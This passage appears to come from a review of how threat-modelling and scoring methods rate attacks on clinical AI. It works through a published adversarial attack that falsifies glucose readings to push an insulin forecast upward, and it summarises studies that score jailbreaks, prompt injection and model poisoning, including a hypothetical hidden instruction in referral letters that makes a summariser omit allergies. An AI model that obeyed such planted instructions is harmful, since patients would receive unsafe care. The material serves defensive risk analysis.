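Success rate and harm can also diverge. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection in medicine, counts serious clinical harm separately from attack success. Across 13 models, attacks in documents the model had looked up caused a larger share of moderate failures than attacks typed in directly. A team that used the success rate to estimate damage would overrate the indirect attacks. "Harm" here is a judgement about what the text could lead to, because no patient followed the advice.

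The glucose experiment by Elnawawy and colleagues likewise measured false predictions on recorded data. For ethical reasons, none of these studies gave anyone a wrong dose, so they provide no figure for P2, the second probability in ISO 14971. An analyst still has to estimate how often a wrong output would lead to a wrong treatment, and how badly that treatment would hurt the patient.

The available records of actual harm cover devices that went wrong for any reason, not attacks specifically. For 2015 to 2024, they include more than 1,460 adverse events with AI-enabled devices, of which about 92% were malfunctions and 7.8% (roughly 114) were injuries. They can't give a rate of harm without data on how often people used the devices, and staff may have left many events unreported.

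A safety team could still use these records to set the severity of a false reading without waiting for an attack. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of the FDA's reports in which over 80% of the events came from problems with acquiring data, which left the device with no data or wrong data. An attacker who injects false readings creates the same situation on purpose. Mitra and colleagues also found relatively more reports for diabetes, heart and neurology devices than for radiology devices, although most authorised devices are in radiology.

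None of the studies above documents an attack on a clinical model in use with patients. The Elekta attack comes closest, but it only stopped a service. Attacks on models could still have happened unnoticed, because a hospital that found a wrong glucose value or a missed tumour would probably record a faulty sensor or a diagnostic error and have little reason to look for an attacker.

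## How do the methods rate one and the same attack?

Elnawawy and colleagues' glucose attack is a useful test case because they specified what the attacker can do and measured how often the attack works. Rating it with STRIDE, DREAD, FMEA and CVSS gives results that range from a category name to a medium severity score. Each result depends heavily on one or two judgements that a reasonable analyst could make differently.

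### The glucose experiment

The attacker wants the system to recommend insulin for a patient who doesn't need it, so they raise the readings from a continuous glucose monitor. The clinical model then forecasts high glucose while the patient's real level is normal or low. Elnawawy and colleagues counted glucose as low below about 70 to 80 mg/dL, and as high above 125 mg/dL in a fasting patient or above 180 mg/dL two hours after a meal.

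The manufacturer of DreaMed Advisor Pro keeps its algorithm confidential, so the researchers instead attacked a public forecasting model that Rubin-Falcone, Fox and Wiens published in 2020. It is a recurrent neural network, which processes a series of readings in order. The data came from OhioT1DM, a public dataset that covers eight weeks and six people with type 1 diabetes. It includes monitor readings about every five minutes, finger-prick readings, insulin doses, carbohydrate intake, heart rate and sleep. Each patient had a personal model, and a seventh model was trained on data from all six.

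The attacker in this experiment can change only the monitor's readings, by intercepting them on the Bluetooth link. The attacker can read finger-prick readings, meals and insulin doses by compromising the phone, but can't change them. The attacker doesn't know the model's structure or parameters and has no access to its training data.

Elnawawy and colleagues generated the false readings with the Universal Robustness Evaluation Toolkit, a general tool for finding inputs that mislead a model. It tries sequences of changes to the permitted values and ranks the results by how well they serve the attacker's goal. The researchers restricted the false readings to 125–499 mg/dL for the fasting attack and 180–499 mg/dL for the after-meal attack. Both ranges end at the highest reading in the dataset.

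The seven models had an average forecasting error of about 18.3 mg/dL before the attack, which increased every model's error. The table shows how often a model predicted high glucose when the true level was normal or low, for the patients with the lowest and highest rates.

| True level | Situation | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% (patient 2) | 100% (patient 5) |
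| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% (patient 2) | 97.9% (patient 5) |
| Low | Fasting | 72.4% (patient 3) | 100% (patient 5) |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% (patient 3) | 100% (patient 5) |

The attack worked more often in the fasting scenario because the attacker had to raise the readings less to reach the threshold. Elnawawy and colleagues suspect that some patients' richer histories made their models harder to mislead, but they did not test this.

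### What the success rates leave open

In this experiment, an attack succeeds if the forecast is above the threshold by any amount. A fasting forecast of 126 mg/dL counts as much as one of 400, although the first would justify little or no extra insulin and the second could lead to a dangerous dose. The success rates therefore don't measure how large the overdoses would be. Elnawawy and colleagues conclude that the errors would cause a potentially fatal overdose, but they did not calculate doses or measure harm.

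The experiment also provides limited evidence about machine learning. All the false readings were in the high range, so a forecast of high glucose was reasonable given the input. A simple dose calculator without machine learning would make the same mistake if it relied on the latest reading. For patient 3 after a meal, most of the false readings did not mislead the model, perhaps because it also used the patient's earlier data.

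Several of the attacker's abilities are assumptions. The researchers changed values in recorded data and did not break into a Bluetooth connection, though they cite published attacks on Bluetooth. The toolkit has to compare candidate readings, so a real attacker would presumably need to try them on the model or a similar one. The limits on the false readings apply to each value separately, so they would allow a jump from 70 to 180 mg/dL within five minutes, which an app could reject as implausible.

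The sample is also small. Each patient's 2,500 test readings cover only about nine days, and readings five minutes apart are not independent trials. For a risk analysis, the variation among the six patients is probably more informative than any single percentage.

### One attack, rated with STRIDE and DREAD

The ratings below are illustrative, and none comes from Elnawawy and colleagues. They all assume that an attacker within Bluetooth range of one patient at home raises the monitor's readings, that the patient or a pump delivers the recommended dose, and that nobody does a finger-prick test first.

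In STRIDE, this attack counts as tampering with the data flow from the monitor to the app. The analyst would add spoofing if the attacker's laptop poses as the monitor. Reading the phone's data is information disclosure. The manufacturer would naturally respond by authenticating each reading, for example with a cryptographic code that the app checks.

DREAD requires five numbers:

| Factor | Rating | Reason |
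|---|---|---|
| Damage | 10 | An insulin overdose can kill. |
| Reproducibility | 7 | For the patients who resisted best, the fasting attack worked in 67.4% and 72.4% of cases. |
| Exploitability | 5 | Published Bluetooth attacks exist, but the attacker must be nearby and needs data from the phone. |
| Affected users | 1 | The attack reaches one patient. |
| Discoverability | 5 | The Bluetooth flaw is public, but the attacker has to find out whether this patient's monitor has it. |

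The mean is (10 + 7 + 5 + 1 + 5) ÷ 5 = 5.6. If the attack reached every user of the app, the rating for affected users would rise from 1 to 10, and the mean would rise to 7.4. Only the second mean exceeds a cut-off of 6.5. The sums are 28 and 37, and both count as high risk on the scale that Huang and colleagues used.

Huang and colleagues' anchors suggest a damage rating of 8, which would make the mean for one patient 5.2. The experiment mainly supports the reproducibility rating, which depends on the patient. If the analyst divides the success percentage by ten, the attack gets a reproducibility rating of about 3 for patient 3 after a meal and 10 for patient 5. The mean then ranges from 4.8 to 6.2 for attacks that differ only in the victim and the time of day.

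### The same attack in an FMEA

In an FMEA, the failure mode is that the monitor's readings are too high, and the attack is one of its causes. The severity is 10. Since nobody has reported a real attack on a glucose system, a team might choose 2 for occurrence. Plausible false readings are very hard to notice at home, which justifies a 9 for detection. The risk priority number is 10 × 2 × 9 = 180.

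A finger-prick test would lower the detection rating because the attacker can't alter its result. If the team rates detection at 3, the risk priority number falls to 10 × 2 × 3 = 60. But that rating is justified only if patients have to do the test before they take the insulin. Many people wear a continuous monitor partly to avoid finger-pricks, and a pump that delivers insulin automatically won't wait for one unless the manufacturer designs it to.

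The occurrence rating has an even larger effect in absolute terms. A team that expects someone to try the attack could choose 5 instead of 2, which raises the number from 180 to 450. Under the rules of the radiotherapy department that recommends a reduction at 125 or more and requires one above 250, the attack would need no action at 60, but a reduction would be recommended at 180 and mandatory at 450. A team that also selects every failure with a severity of 8 or more would examine the attack in all three cases.

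### The same attack in CVSS

In CVSS 3.1, the attacker who uses the Bluetooth flaw must be within Bluetooth range (Adjacent) and get between the monitor and the phone (High complexity), but needs no account and no help from the patient. Scope is Unchanged if the analyst treats the monitor and the app as one system. Integrity is High because the attacker controls the readings that determine the dose. Confidentiality is None because the attacker reads the phone's data through a separate flaw, and Availability is None because the system keeps running.

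impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 1.620

The sum is 5.215, which CVSS rounds up to 5.3 (medium severity). If an analyst sets the integrity requirement to High in the Environmental group, the impact rises to 5.393 and the score to 7.1 (high severity).

The integrity rating affects the score more than the integrity requirement does. An analyst might choose Low because the attacker can change only one kind of data and can't be sure how the model will respond. That would give a Base score of 3.1, which is low severity. MITRE's medical rubric should help analysts choose the rating because it includes a question about whether the flaw affects data used for therapy.

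An analyst might rate the integrity impact as None, for example if the attack is electromagnetic interference at the sensor. The score would then be 0, even though the patient could receive the same overdose. Version 4.0 has the same problem, because the scoring code by FIRST and Red Hat (2023) returns 0 if all six impact ratings are None.

In version 4.0, a suitable vector is CVSS:4.0/AV:A/AC:L/AT:P/PR:N/UI:P/VC:N/VI:H/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N. This version treats getting between the two devices as an Attack Requirement, so Attack Complexity can now be Low. User Interaction becomes Passive because FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) lists using an application over a compromised network as an example of that value.

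FIRST groups the version 4.0 metrics into six sets of levels, where 0 is the most severe. The levels for this attack are:

| Group of metrics | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access (attack vector, privileges, user interaction) | 1 of 0–2 | The attacker must be nearby but needs no account. |
| Difficulty (attack complexity, attack requirements) | 1 of 0–1 | The attacker has to get between the devices. |
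| Impact on the vulnerable system | 1 of 0–2 | Only integrity is lost. |
| Impact on subsequent systems | 2 of 0–2 | The vector treats the monitor and the app as one system. |
| Exploit maturity | 0 of 0–2 | The default assumes that attacks already happen. |
| Impact combined with security requirements | 0 of 0–1 | The integrity requirement is High by default. |

The six levels form the code 111200, which FIRST's look-up table converts into a score. Readers can get the score by entering the vector in NIST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Calculator*.

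The fourth level depends on who scores the attack and where they draw the system's boundary. If the app belongs to another company, an analyst can record a High integrity impact on a subsequent system, which changes the code to 111100. If a hospital adds that the flaw could injure a patient, the value becomes Safety and the code becomes 111000. The attack is the same in all three cases, but the impact on subsequent systems goes from the least to the most severe level.

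A more realistic value for exploit maturity would lower the severity. FIRST prescribes Proof-of-Concept instead of Attacked for a flaw with published attack code and no reported attacks. This rule applies to the Bluetooth flaw in any device, and the flaw may also exist in headphones and keyboards. An attack on someone's keyboard could therefore justify the value Attacked for a glucose monitor.

### The judgement that matters most

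For each method, the table compares the rating above with the rating after one judgement is changed. Of the alternatives discussed above, all of which an analyst could defend, the table uses the one that changes the rating most. The last column assumes the original rating and, for the numerical methods, cut-offs of the kind teams commonly use.

| Method | Result | Most influential judgement | Changed result | What a manufacturer would probably do |
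|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Tampering | Whether the false values arise on the link or inside the monitor | Possibly no matching category, if the monitor is drawn as an outside system | Authenticate the readings sent over Bluetooth |
| DREAD | 5.6 | Affected users: 10 instead of 1 | 7.4 | Deal with higher-scoring threats first |
| FMEA | 180 | Occurrence: 5 instead of 2 | 450 | Add a check that catches false readings before a dose |
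| CVSS 3.1 | 5.3 (medium) | Integrity impact: Low instead of High | 3.1 (low) | Patch the Bluetooth flaw on the normal schedule |
| CVSS 4.0 | 111200 | Subsequent impact: Safety instead of None | 111000 | Patch the flaw, and warn users that it affects safety |

Changing FMEA's detection rating from 9 to 3 divides the result by three, while changing its occurrence rating from 2 to 5 multiplies it by two and a half, so the detection rating has a slightly larger relative effect. The detection rating is also easier to support with evidence, because a manufacturer can test how often patients notice false readings.

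A US manufacturer that found this flaw after the device went on sale would also have to place it on the FDA's chart of exploitability and patient harm. The harm is catastrophic. The exploitability part of the CVSS 3.1 score is 1.620 out of a possible 3.887, so the flaw would fall below the middle of the exploitability axis. The manufacturer would have to decide for itself whether the risk is uncontrolled.

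### Changing the facts instead of the judgement

A method's result may stay the same even when the danger changes, which is a separate problem from disagreement about a rating. In the next table, one fact about the attack changes at a time, and every other rating stays the same.

| Situation | DREAD | FMEA | CVSS 3.1 Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient, nobody checks the readings | 5.6 | 180 | 5.3 |
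| The attacker reaches every user of the app over the internet | 7.4 | 180 | 5.9 |
| Patients must do a finger-prick test before each dose | 5.6 | 60 | 5.3 |
| The attack works in about 30% of cases | 4.8 | 180 | 5.3 |
| The device is a step counter | 3.8 | 18 | 5.3 |

STRIDE classifies the attack in every row as tampering. The CVSS Base score rises slightly, to 5.9, for the attack on every user, but only because the attacker no longer has to be nearby. An internet attack that could reach only one patient would get the same score. The step counter keeps a score of 5.3 because its false readings also count as a complete loss of integrity.

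Of the three numerical methods, only DREAD reflects the lower success rate and only FMEA reflects the finger-prick test. A DREAD analyst could reasonably account for the test by lowering the damage or reproducibility rating, since fewer attacks would end in an overdose, but DREAD doesn't require the analyst to ask whether anyone checks the readings.

The choice of method can therefore affect which remedy looks worthwhile. Patching the Bluetooth flaw removes the vulnerability that CVSS scores. A compulsory finger-prick test leaves the Base score at 5.3, but it gives patients some protection against false readings from any source, including those the patch doesn't address. The test also takes time and causes discomfort several times a day, and none of the four methods includes that burden in its rating.

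## Do assessors agree, and do the scores tell AI attacks apart?

In the glucose example, changing one defensible judgement could change a method's result considerably. How much this matters depends on how often assessors disagree in practice, which researchers have measured for CVSS and FMEA. Even if all assessors agree, a method that rates every attack as high doesn't help anyone decide which attack to deal with first. Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested whether methods' scores distinguish between attacks on language models.

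### CVSS users disagree with each other and with themselves

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to each score four vulnerabilities from a set of eight. Most participants often rated similar vulnerabilities in their jobs. The researchers focused on three CVSS 3.1 metrics that experts had called troublesome.

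| Metric | Vulnerability | Approximate split |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Harmful download in Google Chrome | 70% Network, 30% Local |
| Attack Vector | Harmful PDF in Adobe Acrobat | 60% Local, 40% Network |
| Attack Vector | Interception of an app's traffic | 60% Network, nearly 30% Adjacent |
| User Interaction | Harmful script stored on a website | 58% Required, the rest None |
| Scope | Each of five vulnerabilities | 60% Unchanged, 40% Changed |

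Agreement on Scope was below 0.1 for all five vulnerabilities, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement. One participant compared people's answers to coin tosses. CVSS version 4.0 has no Scope metric, but analysts still have to make a similar judgment about where one system ends and the next begins.

These disagreements would not change the severity class of the Bluetooth attack on the glucose monitor. Its score of 5.3 would rise to 5.9 with Network instead of Adjacent, to 6.1 with Changed Scope, and to 6.8 with both, all medium. The integrity rating matters more because it can change the class. Because the three impact metrics depend heavily on context, Wunder and colleagues did not focus on them. Participants commented 67 times that missing context made the impact metrics unclear, but they said this no more than nine times about any of the three metrics in the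 table. For a clinical model, people may therefore disagree most about ratings that the study did not examine closely.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the same vulnerabilities, mixed with two that were new to them. 68% of them changed the severity class of at least one repeated vulnerability. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed class, about as often up as down.

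Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documentation while scoring were more accurate, but about 30% of the participants had never read it. This gives some support to the guided questions in MITRE's medical rubric.

Two of the eight flaws cause no damage alone and only make other attacks easier. One of them is a missing protection for web cookies, and 15 of the 27 people who scored it twice gave it a different severity class the second time. One participant deliberately chose an unsuitable Attack Vector to get the low score they thought was right. The phone flaw similarly helps an attacker falsify glucose readings, so its scores would probably vary a lot too.

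Only 55% of the participants used the optional Temporal or Environmental scores in CVSS at work, so many never adjust a score for whether a flaw affects an insulin system or a web shop. The participants came from many industries, so the figure may not apply to hospitals.

### Two hospital teams analyse the same process

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two teams from different hospitals in the same English NHS trust. In 2009, each team carried out an FMEA on how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Fourteen of the 70 people invited took part. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, sets out the two teams' results side by side.

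| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | About 50 | About 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Sum of risk priority numbers | 1,165 | 4,518 | |

Each team missed about two-thirds of the failures the other found, and the teams did not agree on the five most important. The mean risk priority number was about 23 for the first team and 90 for the second. If both teams used the same cut-off, the second would probably have far more failures to act on.

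Shebl and colleagues also compared the two analyses with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had anticipated the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. The teams expected most failures to happen at least once a month, while the people who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams' estimates could still be closer to the truth, because hospital staff leave many incidents unreported.

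A comparison of two teams on one process shows that FMEA results can differ this much, but not that they usually do. In *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Ashley and Armitage, 2010), individual team members' scores also varied considerably, and combining them in different ways changed the order of the failures. The order also changed when Rangel and colleagues combined the ratings of nine Ontario physicists in different ways.

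### What experiments with STRIDE measure

STRIDE doesn't produce scores, but two teams using it can still list different threats. Experiments with STRIDE have mostly measured productivity (how many threats a team finds in the time it has) and precision (the share of those threats that are correct). Neither measures agreement, because two teams could do equally well on both without having any threats in common.

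Even these measures have given inconsistent results. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared teams of master's students who checked each element of a diagram with teams who checked each interaction between elements. The interaction teams did better on both measures, but the element teams had done better in the original experiment. According to *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), the difference in the replication was not statistically significant.

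*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a case study with the car industry, comes closer to testing agreement. One team used STRIDE and listed 27 threats, 15 of them with too little detail to judge. The other used eSTRIDE, a variant that steers analysts towards fewer threats, and listed 13. Both teams found the same four correct high-priority threats, and the eSTRIDE team found four more. Since the teams used different variants, the difference in their results may come from the method rather than the analysts.

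Some disagreement between assessors probably starts with the data flow diagram. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* gives all its participants the same finished diagram because drawing one is difficult. For the diabetes system, a shared diagram would settle in advance whether the monitor counts as an outside system.

### Several scoring systems, the same flaws

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied four scoring systems to 600 flaws that Microsoft had disclosed over four months. These were CVSS, CISA's version of SSVC, EPSS, and the Exploitability Index, which estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw. The results agreed very little. Only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four systems, according to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026). That is more than chance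 would produce, since four random lists of 100 would have about 0.5 flaws in common on average, but a hospital could still get very different repair lists depending on which system it used.

The systems measure different things, and a severe flaw may attract no attackers, so this does not mean that anyone scored a flaw wrongly. EPSS, however, can be checked against actual attacks. Fewer than 20% of the flaws that attackers are known to have used had ever reached an EPSS probability of 50% beforehand. An attack doesn't prove that a lower probability was wrong, but a hospital that repaired only flaws above 50% would have missed more than four-fifths of the flaws attackers used.

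Hellsten and colleagues compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and Lockheed Martin's IronMiner on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015, and also found a high degree of disagreement. Three of the six authors work for Lockheed Martin, so the IronMiner results need independent confirmation. As in a hospital, old software in a power network stays in use for years, and attackers can move from one device to another.

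EPSS gave very low probabilities for equipment in electricity substations, because attackers have trouble making money from it. To make the differences easier to see, the researchers extended the forecast from 30 days to a year:

yearly probability = 1 − (1 − 30-day probability)^(365/30)

If a 30-day probability of 0.1% stays constant, it adds up to about 1.2% over a year. An attack on one person's glucose monitor would earn the attacker little money, so EPSS would probably give the monitor's flaws low scores.

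### Fifty-six attacks on language models

Mansour Bahar and Wazan collected eight published attacks for each of seven types. Two types were jailbreaks, which get a model to break its safety rules, either with access to its internals (white-box) or without (black-box). The others were prompt injection, evasion, model extraction, membership inference and poisoning. They rated every attack with DREAD, CVSS, OWASP's method and SSVC's decision tree for software suppliers.

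They then measured how much each factor varied among attacks of the same type. For DREAD and OWASP, they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. For CVSS and SSVC, they used entropy, which is zero if every attack gets the same value.

| System | Varied little | Varied more |
|---|---|---|
| DREAD | Damage (mostly 7 to 9), discoverability (mostly 5 or 6), exploitability, affected users; all around 10% | Reproducibility, up to 21% for prompt injection |
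| CVSS | Attack Vector (Network for 55 of 56 attacks), Privileges Required, User Interaction | Attack Complexity |
| OWASP | Most factors, including skill, motive, ease of discovery and intrusion detection; mostly below 10% | Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability |
| SSVC | Exploitation (proof of concept for 53 of 56), whether attackers can automate the attack | Technical and public-safety impact, slightly |

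Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the existing systems are inadequate for attacks on language models, because their factors don't separate one attack from another.

This conclusion is too strong for total CVSS scores. The metric values published for the 24 jailbreak and poisoning attacks give version 3.1 scores from 3.7 (low) to 9.3 (critical), while the mean DREAD scores of the same attacks range only from 5.8 to 7.8. Four of the 24 published CVSS scores do not match their metric values. For example, two black-box jailbreaks listed at 7.2 should be 5.8.

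Some of the spread in CVSS scores comes from Scope, though. Two of the black-box jailbreaks score 8.2 (high), while a poisoning attack that differs from them only in Scope scores 9.3 (critical). If human scorers agree on Scope barely more than chance, this gap is weak evidence of a real difference between the attacks.

Similar ratings may also be correct. Nearly all the attacks have a published demonstration and work over the internet, so a sound method should rate them alike on those points. Mansour Bahar and Wazan had no independent measure of how dangerous each attack is. They also rated techniques without a particular product in mind, although the damage an attack does depends on the product.

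One of the poisoning attacks targets clinical language models, with breast cancer as the case study. Its ratings differ widely between systems, as shown by a comparison with an attack that poisons the documents a model looks up.

| System | Clinical model poisoning | Retrieval poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| DREAD | 7.2 (high) | 5.8 (medium) |
| CVSS | 5.9 (medium) | 5.9 (medium) |
| OWASP | 4.2 (critical) | 4.0 (critical) |
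| SSVC | Immediate | Scheduled |

DREAD and SSVC distinguish these two attacks, but CVSS has the same value for both on every metric. In DREAD, the clinical attack scores 9 for damage and the other scores 7.

DREAD also distinguished between attacks in *Securing Educational LLMs* (Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers rated four of 50 attacks on language models used in education as critical, including direct prompt injection and multi-step jailbreaks, though another team might have chosen a different four.

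### Language models as scorers

Mansour Bahar and Wazan had three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI) score the attacks, then reviewed the models' reasoning and averaged their ratings. They argued that manual scoring could take months or even years. That seems too pessimistic, at least for CVSS, because participants in Wunder and colleagues' study typically took five minutes per assessment. At that rate, one person could score 56 attacks in about five hours, plus the time to read about them.

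The two researchers tested their procedure on nine known vulnerabilities and considered the results close to the existing assessments. The CVSS values matched completely for seven of the nine. All four SSVC values matched for only one, though usually just one of the four differed. The CVSS match may overstate how well the procedure works, because these ratings had been public for years and the models may have reproduced them from their training data.

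The procedure also affected the spread of the ratings, which the study measured. Averaging three ratings reduces the spread. For example, the models rated the damage from one jailbreak at 6, 5 and 8, and the published rating is 6. But the researchers also asked GPT-4o for distinct OWASP ratings after it gave two attacks identical ones, and such requests increase the spread. It is therefore unclear whether human experts' ratings would have varied more or less.

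GPT-4o also wrongly took discoverability to mean researchers' awareness of the threat, and lowered a rating from 8 to 5 after a correction. Mansour Bahar and Wazan confused discoverability with detectability, and took low ratings to mean that poisoning is hard to detect and therefore more dangerous.

Clinical evidence also suggests that language models are poor substitutes for expert scorers. In the study by Nair and colleagues, the models' ratings of radiotherapy failures hardly matched the experts' ratings.

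The CVSS findings are probably the most reliable part of the study, because human scorers would also choose Network as the attack vector for almost any attack on an online model. The DREAD and OWASP findings are less reliable, because they depend on how a language model uses a ten-point scale.

### How far this applies to clinical AI

None of these studies had several people rate the same attack on a clinical model. The CVSS user study applies most directly to flaws in phones, servers and peripheral devices, where analysts use the same metrics on the same kinds of software. The two FMEA teams worked in hospitals, but they rated a familiar process. Few hospital staff have dealt with an attack on a model, so their ratings of one would probably differ even more.

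Attack Vector would probably vary more for medical devices, because an attacker might reach a diabetes system over the internet, from Bluetooth range or by touching the pump.

A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could give several teams the same diagram and description of the glucose attack, have half the teams use MITRE's rubric, and compare the ratings.

### Is the discussion worth having anyway?

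Defenders of these methods can reply that the numbers are the least important part. Ashley and Armitage suggest that FMEA teams should agree on scores by discussion instead of calculating them from individual ratings, because members hear each other's reasons and may learn from them. Shebl and colleagues doubted the scores but found FMEA useful for mapping and understanding a process of care. At least three-quarters of Wunder and colleagues' participants called CVSS useful, although most knew that scores differ between people. One participant liked the questions in CVSS but not the scoring.

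This is a reasonable defence, and it suggests that teams should record why their members disagreed as well as the final score. If one person rates the integrity impact of a false glucose reading as None and another rates it as High, the team has learned that its members disagree about what the system is supposed to protect, which an average would hide.

But discussion takes time. Westgard quotes an estimate that a typical health-care FMEA takes 96 staff hours, with eight people attending eight 90-minute meetings. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, in which staff proposed 19 analyses and completed eight. Seven of the other 11 did not go ahead because the participants had no time.

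A discussion is also limited by what its participants know. Both antibiotic teams overlooked omitted doses, although they could have learned about the problem from the trust's own incident reports. Hardly any such reports exist for attacks on clinical models, so a team without a security specialist may not think of the attack at all.

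## Which risks does no method reach, and what has been proposed?

Even when assessors agree on every rating, they will miss a risk that their method leaves out. Sometimes the method lacks a factor, and a team can close the gap by adding a rating for it. An added rating doesn't help when the method rates the wrong unit, for example a single flaw when the danger comes from two flaws together.

### Two flaws that are worse together

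Suppose malware with ordinary rights on a patient's phone can read some of the stored meal and insulin records but can't change anything. The CVSS 3.1 vector is AV:L/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:L/I:N/A:N. The impact is 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.412 and the exploitability is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.835, so the score is 3.3 (low severity). A manufacturer that repairs only flaws of medium severity or higher would fix the Bluetooth flaw from the glucose example, which scores 5.3, but not the one on the phone.

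An attacker might then falsify the readings another way, such as through a firmware flaw in the monitor. The phone's records would help with that attack too, because a reading of 220 mg/dL is believable an hour after a large meal but suspicious before breakfast.

A single flaw is the wrong unit of analysis here, because the danger depends on what else the patient uses. A score of 3.3 is reasonable for the phone flaw alone, and no extra metric for that flaw could show the danger. The CVSS rule for chained vulnerabilities doesn't cover the case either, since the phone gives the attacker no access to the monitor. Checking every combination by hand is slow, because ten flaws form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

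### Devices that the manufacturer has never seen

A manufacturer can't list every combination of devices if patients choose their own. Elnawawy and colleagues point out that one user of a diabetes app may have a vulnerable phone and another a vulnerable glucose meter, so the two face different attacks through the same product. Software that people install on their own phone or computer is more likely to have this problem than software sold with its own hardware.

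The choice of devices is growing. Mitra and colleagues list seven automated insulin delivery systems authorised by the FDA, five of which contain components the agency designates as interoperable. One dosing algorithm, Tidepool, works with pumps and glucose monitors from several manufacturers.

The unit of analysis is wrong here too, because the manufacturer analyses its own product, while the attacker faces the whole system that the patient has put together. How much this matters depends on the flaw. One published attack works on all cameras that are sensitive to infrared light, so a manufacturer can plan for it without knowing which brand the patient uses. Another flaw affects only one company's heart monitors, so a manufacturer would have to know that its customers use them to plan for it.

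### One attack, different patients and hours

In the glucose experiment, the same attack succeeded far more often against some patients than others. Elnawawy and colleagues add that a patient's vulnerability varies over time. A falsely high reading at lunch might lead to an overdose that the patient notices and treats with a sugary drink. The same reading at bedtime could cause low blood glucose while the patient is asleep.

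A more precise damage scale wouldn't capture these differences. The analyst would have to rate the attack separately for different patients and situations.

### Who can repair the flaw?

None of the methods covers who is responsible for a repair. Suppose an attacker changes glucose readings by exploiting a flaw in the patient's home router. The router's manufacturer can write an update, but the patient has to install it. The glucose monitor's manufacturer could authenticate the readings so that tampering through the router would be detected, and the app's manufacturer could reject implausible values. A single rating for ease of mitigation can't describe this, because the repair may be easy for one of these parties and impossible for another.

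Who can patch the operating system can also depend on how a system is deployed. The clinical model in d-Nav, an authorised system that recommends insulin doses, can run either on the patient's phone or on a cloud server. Chase and colleagues explain that a cloud customer who rents basic infrastructure still controls the operating system, while one who rents a complete platform has little or no control over it. A manufacturer that rents infrastructure can therefore patch the operating system itself, but one that rents a platform has to wait for the cloud provider to do it.

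A useful rating would therefore include who can make the repair and how hard it is for them. The open research problems that Elnawawy and colleagues list include how to identify the accountable party and hold it to its duty.

### Models that change and outputs that vary

A risk rating can go out of date even without an attack if the model is adaptive, meaning that it keeps learning while in use. For example, the model's performance can decline if its own outputs end up in its training data.

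The methods rate a fixed product, so they don't suit an adaptive model, which changes after it is rated. Locking the model after development keeps the rating valid for longer, but Chase and colleagues note that it can make updates slower and more laborious. That includes updates that would make the model harder to attack.

None of the four methods rates how reliably a repair works, although DREAD rates how reliably an attack works. This gap matters when an AI system's outputs vary between runs. In ordinary software, a tester can usually repeat an error and trace it step by step. Chase and colleagues write that with many AI systems, nobody can fully trace the cause of an error or be completely confident that a solution will always work.

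The methods do not cover the risk that remains after a repair. In a hypothetical example, a hidden instruction in referral letters makes a summarising tool omit an allergy in 20% of cases, and a new filter reduces this to 1%. Among 1,000 such letters, the expected number of omissions falls from 200 to 10. CVSS 3.1 would record an official fix whether the filter stopped 95% of the omissions or all of them. Testing can't easily distinguish these cases, since even 300 runs without a failure only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%.

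### Working back from the overdose: STPA-Sec and SAM

STPA-Sec, the security version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts by identifying harms rather than flaws. It is based on the theory that accidents happen because controls fail to keep a system within safe limits. The analyst draws the system as control loops. In an insulin system, the monitor reports the patient's glucose, the model predicts the future level, the software calculates a dose, and the pump delivers it. The next glucose reading shows the effect of the dose.

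The analyst identifies unsafe actions, such as delivering insulin when glucose is low, and asks how each could happen. The pump might be faulty, or the software might have calculated the right dose for a false glucose reading. The second case can occur without a broken component, so an analysis that looks only for faulty parts could miss it. STPA-Sec analyzes the loop, which includes the people and devices around the model, and this is a better unit of analysis than the single flaws that other methods rate.

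Mitra and colleagues apply it to medical AI with a method called SAM. The analyst works through four stages:

1. The analyst adapts a standard diagram of a medical AI system to the device and adds the flows of data.
2. Two questionnaires establish which peripheral devices are compatible and what technology each one uses. They cover communication protocols, software dependencies, susceptibility to electromagnetic interference, and how people enter and check data.
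3. The analyst searches the CVE catalogue for known flaws in these technologies.
4. For each flaw, a language model writes out how an attacker could use it to mislead the clinical model and harm the patient.

The second stage partly addresses the problem of devices that patients choose. The manufacturer only has to state what makes a device compatible, and the analyst then looks for qualifying products on the market. A manufacturer could warn customers about a vulnerable camera it never expected anyone to use. But somebody has to repeat the search as new products and flaws appear. Mitra and colleagues plan to extend their tools to continuous monitoring.

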